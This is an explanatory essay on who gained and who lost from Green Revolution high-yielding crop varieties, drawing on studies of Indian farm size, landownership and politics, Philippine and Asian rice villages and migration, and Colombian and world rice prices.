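Batabyal (2025), in *Did the Green Revolution Help Some Farmers More Than Others?*, summarises research that measured productivity mainly as revenue per acre, with profit per acre as a second measure. In 1971 and 1982, revenue per acre fell steadily with farm size. By 1999, small farms still had higher revenue per acre than mid-sized ones, but the largest farms had recovered, making the relationship U-shaped, with a low point at about two hectares.

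Chandio and Bevis compared districts within the same state and year to test whether HYVs had caused the change. The U was more pronounced where HYVs had spread further. As the seeds spread, large farms also hired more labour and acquired more machinery and irrigation equipment than mid-sized farms did.

Comparing districts within one state removes the effect of anything they all share, such as state farm policy, but it may not remove differences between them. A district with good canals, roads and banks would have been a better place both to grow HYVs and to buy a tractor. The timing also doesn't quite fit an explanation based on seeds alone. Prahladachar's figures show that HYVs already covered 72 percent of India's wheat area by the mid-1970s, yet the relationship was still roughly a straight line in 1982. Large farms probably needed years of investment before they could get more out of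 the new crops than their neighbours did.

Chandio and Bevis also looked at whether small farms grew into bigger ones. In districts with more HYVs, farms of less than one hectare were less likely to become mid-sized, and there was little evidence that the seeds helped farms of between one and two hectares expand. Land may have become too expensive for small farmers to buy, or families may have felt less need for more land because they could now live on less of it. These explanations have very different implications for how well small farmers did, and we can't tell which is right by counting the farms that grew.

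### The price of a few hours' help

Foster and Rosenzweig (2017), in *Are There Too Many Farms in the World?*, offer an explanation for why mid-sized farms do worst that begins with how farmers hire workers. Farm work comes in bursts that depend on the weather, so farmers mostly hire by the day. They compared what Indian farmers paid for shorter and longer days, and estimate that more than half of a man's wage for an eight-hour day is a fixed amount that the farmer must pay however few hours the man works.

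Suppose hired help costs a fixed 50 rupees a day plus 6.25 rupees an hour. A farmer who needs help for a full eight-hour day pays 100 rupees, or 12.50 an hour. One who needs only two hours pays 62.50 rupees, or about 31 an hour.

A family with one acre can do all the work itself without hiring anyone, and its members can work for neighbours when there is nothing left to do at home. A family with five acres is fully occupied. At busy times it could use another two hours of weeding, but hiring someone for so short a time costs 31 rupees an hour, which may be more than the weeding is worth. A family with 20 acres can keep several labourers busy all day and pays them 12.50 rupees an hour. The crop on the mid-sized farm therefore gets the least labour relative to what it needs.

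Some details support this account. In 34 percent of the farm operations that Foster and Rosenzweig examined in Indian villages, the household neither hired anyone nor sent anyone out to work, and such operations were most common on farms of intermediate size. The same plot needs more work in a wetter year, and when that happened, the average wage rose on smaller plots and fell on larger ones. The U also appeared when Foster and Rosenzweig compared plots belonging to the same farmer. Better access to credit and greater willingness to take risks, both of which large farmers may well have had, cannot explain a difference between two fields with the same owner.

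Hiring costs can explain only why large farms catch up with the smallest. Foster and Rosenzweig attribute the large farms' eventual lead to machines. A higher-capacity machine does the same job more cheaply, but only a farm with enough land can make use of it. They tested this on sprayers, whose capacity they could calculate from the amount of liquid sprayed and the time it took. Larger farms used higher-capacity sprayers, which cost less per unit of capacity. From these figures they estimate that the best size for an Indian farm, at existing wages and with the sprayers then available, is 24 acres, or nearly 10 hectares. The average Indian farm has just over three acres. Sprayers alone are a rather narrow basis for this estimate, and tractors or threshers could give a different result.

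Their paper is about farms in general, not the Green Revolution, but HYVs probably made both problems more important. With more weeding and spraying to do in less time, more farmers would have needed extra workers for a few hours, and a large farmer with a good sprayer would have saved more by owning it. If so, even a perfectly scale-neutral seed would help some sizes of farm more than others.

### More small farms, but not more large ones

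Dwyer (2024), in *Farming on the Margin*, found that HYV adoption increased the number of very small farms in a district but not the number of large ones. Total farmland did not change, so the average farm got smaller. Critics of the Green Revolution had instead predicted that large farms would buy out their neighbours, as we might expect if large farms were becoming more productive.

Districts that adopted HYVs quickly might have differed from others in many ways, so Dwyer used a shift-share approach. This usually means predicting a district's adoption from its initial characteristics and the technology's spread elsewhere, then using the prediction instead of the actual figure. Dwyer's explanation is that families often farm land without a formal title, and as that land becomes more productive, they divide small farms into smaller ones, while large holdings stay as they are.

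Dwyer's simulations suggest that HYVs had the opposite effect on the country as a whole. Without them, food would have become more expensive and even more families would have ended up on tiny farms. A comparison of districts cannot detect this, because HYVs also lowered food prices in districts that grew few of them.

In *Can Labor Market Imperfections Explain Changes in the Inverse Farm Size–Productivity Relationship?* and related work, Klaus Deininger and colleagues examined how small farms' advantage in output per acre shrank in India. In 1982, a farm with 10 percent more land than another produced about 7.3 percent more. By 2007, such a farm produced about 9.5 percent more. On these figures, doubling a farm's size would have reduced output per acre by about 17 percent in 1982 and by only about 3 percent in 2007.

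Most of these findings are compatible. Deininger and colleagues summarise the whole range of farm sizes with a single number. That number moves towards equality if the largest farms improve, even when mid-sized farms still lag, so their result does not contradict a U-shaped pattern. Similarly, the number of very small farms will rise if they rarely grow and families keep dividing them. Together, the studies suggest that large farmers in India pulled ahead mainly by investing in land they already had, and much less by taking over other people's land.

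It is harder to say how much of this was due to HYVs. Deininger and colleagues think small farms lost their advantage mainly because labour markets worked better and hired workers became nearly as productive as family members, possibly because of machines. Some of that would have happened with the old seeds too. If large farms do use land better, it is also unclear why more land did not pass to them. Families may have kept small plots for security because they had few other ways to earn a living, but these results don't establish that.

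### Who owns the land now

*Land Inequality in India* (Bharti, Blakeslee and Malik, 2026) includes people who have no farm, whom studies of farm size leave out. It uses a 2011 national census that recorded landownership, and covers about 650 million people in 270,000 villages across ten large states. On average, 46 percent of households in a village own no land, and the largest landowner holds about 12 percent of the village's land. In nearly 4 percent of villages, a single owner has more than half.

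They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which on their scale is 0 if every household owns the same amount of land and 100 if one household owns all of it. The average village has a Gini of 71. Among landowners alone the figure is 46, so landlessness contributes more to the total than differences in farm size do. If all landowners had plots of the same size, a village where 46 percent of households owned no land would still have a Gini of 46. WID.world's *Land Inequality in India* (2026), a short summary of the research, adds that the top 10 percent of households own 44 percent of the land and the top 1 percent own 18 percent.

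Bharti and colleagues then tried to explain why some villages are more unequal than others. The area's suitability for farming accounts for 7.0 percent of the variation. Historical factors, including colonial rule and caste, account for 7.8 percent, and access to markets for 3.5 percent. More than four-fifths of the variation remains unexplained, so any simple account of Indian land inequality is likely to be wrong.

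Villages with better farming conditions are more unequal. Owners of more than 10 hectares hold a larger share of the land there, small farmers hold less, and more households are landless. Being inside the area an irrigation scheme serves raises the Gini by about one point. The census covers a single year, so we cannot tell from it what HYVs did to landownership, though the pattern looks rather like what the critics expected of the Green Revolution. Powerful families may have taken the best land long before semi-dwarf wheat was bred, and earlier surveys suggest that land inequality has persisted for decades.

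In parts of India, the British gave landlords known as zamindars extensive rights over whole estates and made them responsible for paying the tax on them. Elsewhere they dealt directly with individual farmers or with villages. India abolished the zamindari system after independence, but its effects on landownership have lasted. Bharti and colleagues compared villages close to the old borders between the two kinds of area, where soil and climate should be much the same. The Gini was 3 to 4 points higher on the zamindari side. That is a modest difference on a scale of 100, but it was still there about 60 years after the zamindars lost their rights. Where people have moved out of farming, inequality is still linked to landlord history but no longer to good land.

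Punjab had almost none of these big landlords, because the British made its villages jointly responsible for the tax. This may partly explain why its small farmers had good irrigation and could keep up with larger ones. It also makes Punjab a poor guide to what happened in the old landlord districts.

### Banditry in the landlord districts

In *Weapons of the Weak*, Dasgupta (2021) studied how the rural poor reacted to the new wealth around them by matching digitised crime records from Indian districts with estimates of HYV cultivation there over time. He found that the spread of HYVs contributed to a wave of dacoity, which Indian law defines as robbery by a gang of five or more. *Technological Change, Inequality, and Social Unrest*, a newer version of the paper, adds that the relationship was concentrated in districts with a history of zamindari tenure.

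A plausible explanation, he thinks, is that less of the gain reached wages in those districts. Bigger harvests raise wages only if farmers have to compete for workers. If one family owns most of the land, labourers have no other employer nearby, and the family can keep wages low even when an extra worker is worth more to it than before. Some evidence from elsewhere in India supports the general idea. Along old feudal borders that still separate areas of more and less concentrated landownership, women's farm wages are lower where land is more concentrated. Men's wages are not lower there, and men find it easier to travel to other employers.

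This is still an inference from where the crimes took place, and it does not show that HYVs caused wages to rise less in the zamindari districts than elsewhere. Even in Ferozepur, which had no such history, labourers' share of output fell when farmers switched to the new varieties, so at most the landlord districts had a worse form of a problem that also occurred elsewhere.

Other explanations are possible. Bigger harvests gave gangs more to steal, and a village with one very rich family may have been an especially attractive target. Police may have recorded robberies more carefully as districts grew richer. The British state had fewer officials in many places where landlords collected the tax, so policing may have been weaker there long afterwards. District records cannot show whether the robbers were poor labourers or professional criminals, so it is hard to interpret dacoity as a protest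 against inequality.

Estimates of the seeds' effect also have to separate it from the effect of weather. Iyer and Topalova (2014) found that unusual rainfall affected several types of crime in Indian districts over four decades. Irrigation protects farmers from drought, so districts with many HYVs, which tended to be irrigated, would have reacted to bad years differently from districts without them.

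The evidence linking the Green Revolution to riots between Hindus and Muslims is weaker. In *Technology in Agriculture and Religious Conflict*, Bhattacharya (2024) examined riots from 1957 to 1985, using each district's irrigation in 1966 to predict how far HYVs would spread. The study found that the Green Revolution made riots last about 1 percent longer. It also estimated increases in the number of riots and deaths, but these were not statistically significant. Bhattacharya suggests that machines reduced the demand for labour and left people with less to lose from fighting. That may be true of some districts, but most of the studies in Prahladachar's review found that HYVs themselves increased the demand for labour. Dasgupta's results make it fairly likely that the seeds contributed to conflict in some landlord districts, but they are not good evidence that the Green Revolution made rural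 India as a whole more violent.

### Farmers' parties

Dasgupta found no sign that the spread of HYVs won votes for left-wing parties, which labourers might have supported if they felt left behind. He suggests that robbery substituted for redistribution through elections. Farmers with enough land to profit from the seeds were much more successful in politics.

The Congress party had won every national election since independence until it lost in 1977. Dasgupta (2018), in *Technological Change and Political Turnover*, argues that HYVs played a pivotal part in ending its dominance. In an extract that appeared as ThePrint's *Game-changing Green Revolution may have led to Congress party's decline in India*, he describes a "middle peasantry" that made up roughly 30 percent of the population. These farmers mostly belonged to lower and intermediate castes, and they had enough land to benefit from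 the new technology. (They were not necessarily the farmers at the bottom of the U. A family with several hectares could earn less per acre than its neighbours and still be much better off than before.)

HYVs gave these farmers more money to spend on politics and more reason to want power. Families that grew traditional wheat mainly to eat needed little from the government, but those that grew HYVs to sell depended on the state for much of their fertilizer, electricity and credit, and cared a great deal about the price the government paid for grain. The leaders of Congress came mostly from the cities and the upper castes, so many farmers turned to agrarian and regional parties. Dasgupta's book *Agrarian and Political Transformation in the Developing World* adds that commercial farming weakened the ties between landlords and peasants that Congress had relied on to bring in rural votes.

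Dasgupta's evidence covers more than 20,000 election races between 1957 and 1987. Farmers might have adopted HYVs faster in places where Congress was already in trouble, so he used the date the seeds arrived and how suitable each district was for growing them. *Development and Dominant Parties*, an early version of the research, measured suitability by irrigation and tested whether Congress lost more support after 1965 in districts that already had irrigation than in districts that did not.

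He also checked whether higher income alone explained the result. Good rains make farmers richer too, but they did not change voting in the same way. This supports his view that farmers needed a lasting reason to organise. But a good monsoon raises income for only one year, and people may react differently to a permanent rise.

The method works only if irrigated districts would otherwise have kept voting like the rest. This is hard to judge for the 1977 election, which followed almost two years of emergency rule. During that time, Indira Gandhi's government jailed its opponents and carried out a sterilisation campaign that was especially harsh in north India, where farmers also grew most of the HYV wheat. The Emergency probably explains part of Congress's defeat, but it cannot explain all of it, because Charan Singh had founded a farmers' party in Uttar Pradesh in the late 1960s. Farmers'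 parties also helped to beat Congress again in 1989, long after the Emergency.

Breaking the hold of one party gave many rural people representation for the first time. But the farmers' parties mainly wanted cheaper fertilizer, water and electricity, and higher grain prices. Cheaper inputs are worth most to the families who farm the most land, and higher grain prices hurt labourers who buy their food.

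## Rice villages in the Philippines: regions with water and regions without

In Punjab, small farmers kept up with larger ones partly because their irrigation was just as good. Many rice farmers elsewhere in Asia had no irrigation. Some relied on rain to water fields in the hills, and others farmed low-lying land where floods could drown a short plant. HYVs generally did badly in these areas, so a whole region could fall behind even if everyone in it owned the same amount of land.

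Vernon Ruttan in 1977, and Michael Lipton and Richard Longhurst in 1989, thought that the Green Revolution had made incomes more unequal between regions, according to *Effect of modern rice varieties and irrigation on household income distribution* (Thapa, Otsuka and Barker, 1992). The question mattered to rice breeders because some people wanted them to spend more of their budget on poor land, although varieties for such land are harder to breed and each one suits only a small area, as *New Technologies and the Competitiveness of High- and Low-potential Rural Areas* (Otsuka and Delgado, 1995) explains.

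### Villages with and without irrigation

In *Modern rice technology and regional wage differentials in the Philippines*, Otsuka, Cordova and David (1990) compared rice villages in favourable and unfavourable areas. Populations grew faster in villages that adopted more HYVs in the 1970s. Yet by 1986, labourers in villages with few HYVs earned about as much as those in villages with many.

IRRI also surveyed 369 households in five typical villages in 1985. *Green Revolution, Land Reform, and Household Income Distribution in the Philippines* (Otsuka, Cordova and David, 1992) is based on that survey. Two villages were in Central Luzon, the rice plain north of Manila, and three were on the island of Panay. Each region had one fully irrigated village and one that depended on rain but rarely suffered floods or drought. The fifth village, in the mountains of Panay, was prone to drought. The sample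 included 80 landless households, which a survey of farms alone would have missed.

Otsuka, Cordova and David concluded that people had moved to the favourable areas until wages evened out. Their evidence is indirect. Villages can grow for reasons unrelated to rice, such as a new road, and equal wages in 1986 do not prove that HYVs had ever made them unequal. Wage data from soon after the seeds arrived would help, and India has some. Studies from the early 1970s found wage gaps between regions there, but a survey in the late 1980s did not.

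### One wage and two rents

Suppose a country has a wet region and a dry one, each with 100 hectares of rice land and 100 labourers. At first the regions are equally productive, and in both a labourer earns 100 a year and a hectare earns its owner 50 a year in rent. A new seed then raises the wet region's output by half for any given number of labourers. It does nothing for the dry region, and the price of rice stays the same.

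If nobody could move, farmers in the wet region would bid for the same 100 labourers until the wage reached 150. But a labourer from the dry region could then earn 50 more by moving, so people leave. In this example, each person who moves makes workers scarcer in the dry region, raising the wage there by 1, and lowers the wage in the wet region by 1.5. The two wages meet at 120, after 20 people have moved.

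| | Before the seed | After, if nobody moves | After, if people move freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage in the wet region | 100 | 150 | 120 |
| Wage in the dry region | 100 | 100 | 120 |
| Rent per hectare, wet region | 50 | 75 | 108 |
| Rent per hectare, dry region | 50 | 50 | 32 |

Labourers from the dry region each gain 20, including the 80 who never leave home. Landowners there lose more than a third of their rent, because they pay more for labour and the same number of workers produces no more on their land than before. Landowners in the wet region gain the most, since the migrants increase their harvest and hold down the wage. A dry-region family with one hectare and one worker ends up with 152 instead of 150, but only if it works part of the time for wages.

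In reality, the price of rice also fell, which hurt dry-region landowners further but made labourers' food cheaper. *Technology, production environment, and household income* (Renkow 1994) finds that when only some areas can adopt a technology, its effect on household incomes depends heavily on whether the economy is open or closed.

The chain starts with farmers wanting more workers. Otsuka and Delgado think that HYVs had a modest effect on total labour per hectare in any one season, but that farmers hired noticeably more of that labour. HYVs also matured faster. In irrigated fields the growing season fell from 150 days to 110, according to IRRI's magazine Rice Today. This made it easier to grow two crops a year, which created work in more months.

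Farmers could have bought machines instead of hiring migrants. David and Otsuka (1990), in *The Modern Seed-Fertiliser Technology And Adoption Of Labour-Saving Technologies*, found no sign that Philippine farmers who grew HYVs were more likely to use tractors or threshers. The relative prices of labour and machines mattered most. But farmers who grew HYVs did seem more likely to sow seed straight into the field, which saves the work of transplanting.

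### Seven countries

The Philippine research was part of an IRRI project that also covered Indonesia, Thailand, Bangladesh, Nepal, India and China. Its results appeared in *Modern rice technology and income distribution in Asia*, edited by David and Otsuka (1994). According to a Japanese review of the book, *アジアにおける稲作近代技術と所得分配* (Yokoyama, 1996), between 1985 and 1988 researchers surveyed 40 to 70 villages with different water supplies in each country, then studied households closely in a few typical villages.

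The table gives results that Otsuka and Delgado took from the project. In each pair, the first figure is for irrigated villages and the second for rain-fed ones. Wages are in kilograms of unmilled rice per day.

| Area | Adoption of HYVs (%) | Yield (tonnes per hectare) | Wage for transplanting | Wage for harvesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines (Central Luzon) | 100 / 100 | 4.7 / 4.0 | 6.5 / 6.8 | 21.2 / 17.6 |
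| Indonesia (Lampung) | 100 / 100 | 4.4 / 3.3 | 9.8 / 9.3 | 15.8 / 18.6 |
| Thailand (Central Plain) | 61 / 0 | 3.8 / 1.3 | 17.5 / 15.9 | 23.3 / 24.1 |
| India (Tamil Nadu) | 97 / 83 | 4.2 / 2.8 | 4.3 / 5.3 | 5.8 / 8.4 |
| Nepal (Central Tarai) | 85 / 5 | 2.4 / 1.9 | 4.7 / 4.9 | 4.4 / 4.9 |

Thailand is the best test, because its rain-fed villages grew no HYVs. Irrigated land there yielded nearly three times as much rice as rain-fed land, yet the transplanting wage was only 10 percent higher and the harvesting wage was slightly lower. The Philippine and Indonesian rows are much weaker tests, because the rain-fed villages in them had fully adopted HYVs. (Yokoyama reports that in the Philippines as a whole, adoption was only 30 to 50 percent in areas that often suffered drought or flooding.) Wages differed far more between countries than within them, as we would expect if people moved easily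 between villages but rarely across borders.

In Tamil Nadu, labourers earned more in the villages with poorer water. Migration alone may not explain this, because irrigation also encouraged farmers to buy tractors, which would have reduced the demand for labour in the same places where high-yielding varieties increased it.

Returns to land diverged, much as in the example. *Modern rice variety adoption and factor-market adjustments in Indonesia* (Sudaryanto and Kasryno 1994) found that HYVs and irrigation contributed to the gap in returns to land but did not explain differences in wages. It also found that farms were much larger in the unfavourable areas, which may have made up for some of the difference. At the rents in the example, a family with four dry hectares would earn 128 from its land, and a family with one wet hectare would earn 108. But in the Philippines, Bangladesh, India and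 Nepal, farms were about the same size in both kinds of area. Yokoyama suggests that legal limits on buying and renting land were one reason.

Landowners in dry areas could also replace some of their rice with other crops or livestock. In Central Luzon, farm households in the irrigated village got 67 percent of their income from rice and 18 percent from other crops and livestock. In the rain-fed village, each source provided about 43 percent. Otsuka and Delgado point out that switching crops helps landlords as well as workers, whereas migration helps only workers.

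### What "not significantly" means

*Modern Rice Technology and Income Distribution in Asia* concludes that uneven adoption "did not significantly worsen income distribution". The research in Nepal shows that this phrase can describe a large change.

Thapa and colleagues surveyed two villages 25 kilometres apart in the Tarai, Nepal's southern plain. All the farms in Anandban had irrigation, but only 11 percent of the land in Ramapur did. Farm households earned an average of 28,900 rupees a year in Anandban and 16,600 in Ramapur, mainly because irrigated land could also grow good crops in the dry season. Landless households earned 9,700 rupees in Anandban and 8,400 in Ramapur, but those in Ramapur were smaller, so their income per person was slightly higher. This difference may be due to chance, since the survey included only 15 landless households from each village.

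Thapa and colleagues then estimated what farmers would have earned without HYVs. By this estimate, HYVs raised inequality slightly. The Gini coefficient (here on a scale from 0 to 1) for the two villages together was 0.480 with HYVs and would have been 0.469 without them.

That small rise is the net result of two larger changes in opposite directions. HYVs increased the contribution of land income to the Gini from 0.067 to 0.148, while the contribution of labour income fell from 0.049 to almost nothing because farm families did less of the work in their own rice fields and hired landless people to do it. Hiring makes measured incomes more equal, but a family that can afford to hire a neighbour and rest is hardly worse off. The Gini therefore excludes part of what farmers gained. It also excludes some of what labourers gained, because the calculation leaves out any rise in wages that HYVs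 caused.

A more serious problem is that the survey left out the landlords, mainly because reliable figures for their incomes were hard to get. They owned between 8 and 14 hectares each, and if the return to irrigated land rose as much as these results suggest, they may have gained more than anyone in the sample. Ramapur also grew high-yielding varieties on 80 percent of its rice land, so the Green Revolution had largely reached it too.

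In the two-region example, how evenly the gains are spread depends on who owns the land. Total income rises by 8,000. The 200 labourers gain 4,000 between them, landowners in the wet region gain 5,800 and landowners in the dry region lose 1,800. If hundreds of families share the land in the wet region, most people gain similar amounts. If one family owns all of it, that family gains more than all the labourers combined, even though every labourer in the country earns the same wage.

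In the Philippines, land reform changed who received the higher return to land. From 1972 the government gave many tenants in the best rice areas a fixed rent or the right to buy their fields in instalments. In a study of five villages, cited in an overview by FFTC, a Taiwan-based agricultural research centre, substantial income moved from landlords to tenants only where yields had grown significantly.

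### Where moving was difficult

Migration evens out wages only if people can afford to move. If moving in the example cost the equivalent of 30 a year, people would stop leaving once the gap had narrowed to 30. The wage would be 138 in the wet region and 108 in the dry one, so labourers in the dry region would gain less than half as much as they would if moving were free.

Distance seems to have affected wages in Nepal. *Labor market effect of modern rice technology and its implications* (Upadhyaya, 1988) found that wages mostly did not depend on how many HYVs a village grew, but were lower in villages far from industrial or commercial centres and in villages where more households employed permanent labourers. Seasonal workers went where HYVs were common, while people who moved for good went where there was land. In the Philippines, *The Effects of Transaction Costs on Labor Market Participation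 and Earnings* (Lanzona and Evenson, 1997) estimated the cost of trading in different villages and found that these costs may explain part of the income gap between families with and without land.

Chinese law restricted migration, so people in poor areas could not move freely to find work. The Chinese part of the project studied hybrid rice, which yielded about 15 percent more than the earlier HYVs. The researchers were concerned about regional inequality, but farmers who did not grow the hybrids earned more from other crops and from jobs outside farming, and the overall income gap was not very large. Hybrids also needed less labour than the earlier HYVs, so workers from other regions might not have gained much even if they had been free to move.

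Wages can also become equal at a low level. If workers from unfavourable areas cannot easily move, farmers in favourable areas may buy machines instead of paying more, which can keep wages low in both places. Population growth can have a similar effect. *How to Facilitate or Stifle Economic Development* (James and Roumasset, 1992) describes falling real farm wages, growing landlessness and worsening poverty in the Philippines, with some differences between regions. This is compatible with the finding that wages were equal in 1986, because labourers in dry and irrigated villages may have earned the same amount while both were getting poorer.

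### When rice mattered less

From the mid-1980s, falling prices and stagnant yields reduced what farmers in the Philippines earned from rice, while jobs outside farming became more common. For *Income distribution in rice-growing villages during the post-Green Revolution periods*, Estudillo, Quisumbing and Otsuka (2001) returned to the five villages in 1998 and interviewed 247 of the original households.

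The share of farm households' income that came from outside farming had risen from 17 to 40 percent in Central Luzon and from 36 to 76 percent in Panay. Panay's farm households now received about three times as much from relatives working elsewhere as from rice, although a drought in 1998 exaggerates the difference. Wages for preparing land and transplanting, adjusted for the price of rice, had risen by a factor of 1.5 to 2. Estudillo and colleagues attribute the rise in wages to competition from other employers, since farm technology and rice prices had not changed in ways that would make farmers want more labour.

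Income gaps between the five villages narrowed, so a village's water supply mattered less to how well its people lived. But among households present in both surveys, inequality within Central Luzon barely changed (the Gini went from 0.46 to 0.45), and within Panay it rose (from 0.40 to 0.47). Farm income accounted for 57 percent of Panay's inequality in 1985 and 9 percent in 1998. Landless families were also more likely to have left the villages by then, and Estudillo and colleagues think inequality would have been substantially higher if they had stayed.

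Landholding had become a less reliable indicator of who was well off. Estudillo (1995), in *Land concentration and income distribution in the Philippines*, found that between 1971 and 1991 landholdings became more concentrated while farm household incomes became more equal, and linked this to high-yielding varieties, land reform and off-farm work. Genetically modified maize later had a somewhat similar effect. Bequet (2022) found that landholding became more unequal in the Philippine municipalities that benefited most from the maize, with no apparent harm to household incomes or worsening of poverty.

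Education replaced land as the main source of inequality. In 1985, households whose workers had been to secondary school earned well over twice as much outside farming as similar households with less schooling, and college added little to that. By 1998, secondary school brought no measurable advantage, but a household whose workers had all been to college earned about 3.3 times as much outside farming as one whose workers had only primary schooling or less. Owning more land did not directly raise a family's earnings outside farming. It may have helped the next generation, though, because farmers' sons averaged ten years of schooling and landless labourers' sons averaged six.

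## Colombia and the world grain market: who gained when food became cheaper

Most of the cases so far concern people who grew grain or worked in the fields, but many more people only bought it. Colombia traded very little rice, so when its harvests grew from the late 1960s, growers had to sell the extra rice at home and the price fell. In *The Impact of High-Yielding Rice Varieties in Latin America*, Scobie and Posada (1976) estimated how much rich and poor households gained from this and how much growers lost. They worked at the International Center for Tropical Agriculture (CIAT) in Colombia, which had helped to breed the new rice, so they had some stake in the findings.

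### Rice for irrigated land

Colombia's agriculture ministry started a national rice programme in 1957, with help from the Rockefeller Foundation, after a virus damaged the tall American variety that most farmers grew. CIAT joined the work in 1967, and the breeders began to use semi-dwarf lines from IRRI. High-yielding varieties covered almost none of Colombia's irrigated rice land in 1966 and 99 percent of it in 1974. It probably helped that growers had already changed varieties several times and that their national federation sold seed and gave advice.

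Irrigated rice yields rose from 3.0 tonnes per hectare in 1966 to 5.2 in 1974. In the uplands, where rice depended on rain, the new plants were of little use and yields stayed at around 1.5 tonnes. National output more than doubled, from 680,000 tonnes to 1.57 million. Upland farms grew half of the crop in 1966 but only 9 percent by 1975.

Between 1965–69 and 1970–74, the price farmers received for rice fell by 28 percent after inflation. The price of first-grade rice in Bogotá's shops fell by only 14 percent, partly because the shop price also covers milling and transport. Scobie and Posada found no evidence that millers and merchants used the change to make unusual profits. Lower grades of rice became cheaper relative to first-grade rice, so poor families who bought them may have saved more than the Bogotá figure suggests.

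### What buyers gained

Scobie and Posada estimated the gains by comparing Colombia with an imaginary Colombia that had no HYVs and therefore much less rice. They divided the savings from cheaper rice among income groups, then subtracted each group's share of the cost of the research. The table shows some of their results.

| Household income (pesos a year) | Net gain (pesos a year) | Gain as a share of income |
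|---|---|---|
| Up to 6,000 | 385 | 12.8% |
| 12,001–18,000 | 530 | 3.5% |
| 24,001–30,000 | 348 | 1.3% |
| 48,001–60,000 | 200 | 0.4% |
| Over 84,000 | 135 | 0.1% |

On these estimates, the poorer half of households had 14 percent of the country's income but received more than 60 percent of the net gains. Poor families gained most in proportion to their income because they spent a larger share of it on rice. In the city of Cali, rice made up 5.1 percent of spending by households with incomes below 18,000 pesos and 1.2 percent by those with incomes above 120,000.

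But the spending figures also suggest that the table exaggerates the difference. They imply that a given fall in the price was worth about four times as much to a poor household in Cali as to a rich one, relative to what each spent, whereas the table shows a more than hundredfold difference between the bottom and the top. A rich household probably also spent more pesos on rice (1.2 percent of 120,000 is 1,440, while 5.1 percent of 18,000 is 918), so it should have saved more pesos. Scobie and Posada (1978), in *The Impact of Technical Change on Income Distribution*, nevertheless concluded that the poorest households gained disproportionately in absolute as well as relative terms. The absolute claim is doubtful, though the relative one is well supported. Both also depend on the assumption that rice consumption followed the same pattern in rural families as in urban ones.

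The estimated gains also depend on the assumption that Colombia would not have imported rice without HYVs. Scobie and Posada calculated that without HYVs, growers in 1974 would have supplied only about a third as much rice at the same price. The price would have had to roughly double, given their elasticities of 0.235 for supply and 0.449 for demand. Colombia had charged a tariff of 45 to 55 percent on imported rice, but merchants might well have found it worth paying if the price had doubled. Imports would have kept the price down, so the seeds probably saved buyers less than the estimates suggest.

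### What growers and labourers lost

Upland growers had not adopted the new rice varieties but sold in the same market, so part of what buyers gained was money these farmers no longer received. The smallest upland farms lost the largest share of their income. Scobie and Posada call these smallest farms a minor group of about 6,000, though they estimate that Colombia had 36,000 upland rice farms of all sizes in 1970.

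The number of upland farms that grew rice as their main crop fell by 56 percent between 1959 and 1970, and most of that decline came before high-yielding varieties could have had much effect. But the area of upland rice was still growing in the mid-1960s, and it then fell from 236,000 hectares in 1966 to 96,000 in 1974.

Scobie and Posada also estimated that irrigated growers would have earned more without the HYVs they had adopted, which is harder to believe. Between the late 1960s and the early 1970s, the cost of growing a tonne of irrigated rice fell by 425 pesos and the price fell by about 400, so the margin widened slightly, from 36 pesos to 61. A small difference between two large numbers is not very reliable, but these growers also sold far more rice, and they more than doubled the area they planted between 1970 and 1974.

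They lost only compared with the hypothetical Colombia, where rice was scarce and expensive and nobody imported it. The model also makes a loss more likely because it shifts supply by a percentage of output, which is closer to the pivot described in the first section than to a parallel shift.

The income estimates leave out farm labourers, who may have lost a lot. An upland hectare took about 95 days of work a year, mostly by hand, while a mechanised irrigated hectare took 35. As production moved to irrigated land, the total work on Colombia's rice farms fell by a third between 1965 and 1975, from 27.8 million days to 18.7 million. In much of Asia, though, HYVs had increased the demand for hired labour. Scobie and Posada suggest that new jobs in milling and distribution could have made up for the loss, but they did not measure those jobs.

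The research funded by Colombia's public and private sectors brought a very high return for the country as a whole. Scobie and Posada estimated it at 94 percent a year, counting foreign contributions as a cost. They also assigned part of the cost to growers, so by their estimates growers helped pay for research that reduced their incomes.

### If Colombia had exported

Buyers received the gains largely because growers had nowhere else to sell. Colombia protected its manufacturers from imports, which kept the peso overvalued and made it hard to export rice at a profit. By the mid-1970s the domestic price of rice had fallen so far that exports looked profitable anyway. Scobie and Posada expected that if Colombia became a regular exporter, later gains would go to its growers and to foreign consumers.

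Latin America as a whole exported too little rice to affect the world price, so once Colombia was exporting, a bigger harvest would have meant more exports instead of cheaper rice in Bogotá. The growers who gained would mostly have been large ones, because irrigated farms of more than 50 hectares produced almost 70 percent of the country's rice in 1970. With the same seed and farms, trade would have moved much of the gain from poor urban families to large landowners.

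In *Tecnologías de mejoramiento de germoplasma que benefician al consumidor*, Sanint and Rivas Ríos (2000) projected how trade would affect who gains from better cattle and rice technology in Latin America and the Caribbean. In a closed economy, consumers would receive 86 percent of the benefits. If the model allowed exports but not imports, producers would receive 48 percent, because they could sell abroad whenever the local price fell too low. These projections ignore the many distortions in world farm trade. Economists would expect exports to shift gains toward producers, but the exact shares depend on the model.

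### The world without the new seeds

The world is a closed economy, so when many countries grew more grain at once, the world price fell. Evenson and Gollin's *The Green Revolution at the End of the Twentieth Century* (2001), a study for the donor group that funds IRRI, CIMMYT and CIAT, estimated how far the new varieties had lowered food prices. It used IFPRI's IMPACT model, which calculates the prices that balance supply and demand for 18 farm commodities across 37 countries and regions. The model's baseline drew on work by Mark Rosegrant and colleagues at IFPRI, and included the contributions of plant breeding, markets, roads and irrigation to farm productivity. Evenson and Gollin then removed all of developing countries' gains from plant breeding since 1965, but kept those of rich countries.

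Their low estimate removes only the direct effect of the new varieties, while their high estimate assumes that without those varieties, developing countries would also have lost some of their other improvements in farming. The table combines their results with further detail from Evenson.

| Around 2000, without the breeding gains | Difference from the baseline |
|---|---|
| Price of rice | 80–124% higher |
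| Price of wheat | 29–61% higher |
| Price of all food crops | 35–66% higher |
| Food crop harvests in developing countries | 16–19% lower |
| Food crop harvests in rich countries | 5–7% higher |
| World area under food crops | 2.8–4.6% larger |
| Malnourished young children in developing countries | 6–8 percentage points more |

Rice prices change more than wheat prices because rich countries grow about half of the world's wheat but very little of its rice. When wheat becomes expensive, their farmers plant more and export the extra grain to poorer countries. Real food prices fell by about 35 percent between 1965 and 2000. Without the breeding gains, they would have fallen by only 12 percent on the low estimate of breeding's effect, and risen by 8 percent on the high one.

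The malnutrition estimate amounts to 32 to 42 million children. In South Asia, the share of young children who were malnourished would have been 12 to 15 percentage points higher. These figures come from the model, not from surveys of children, so they are much less certain than the fall in prices.

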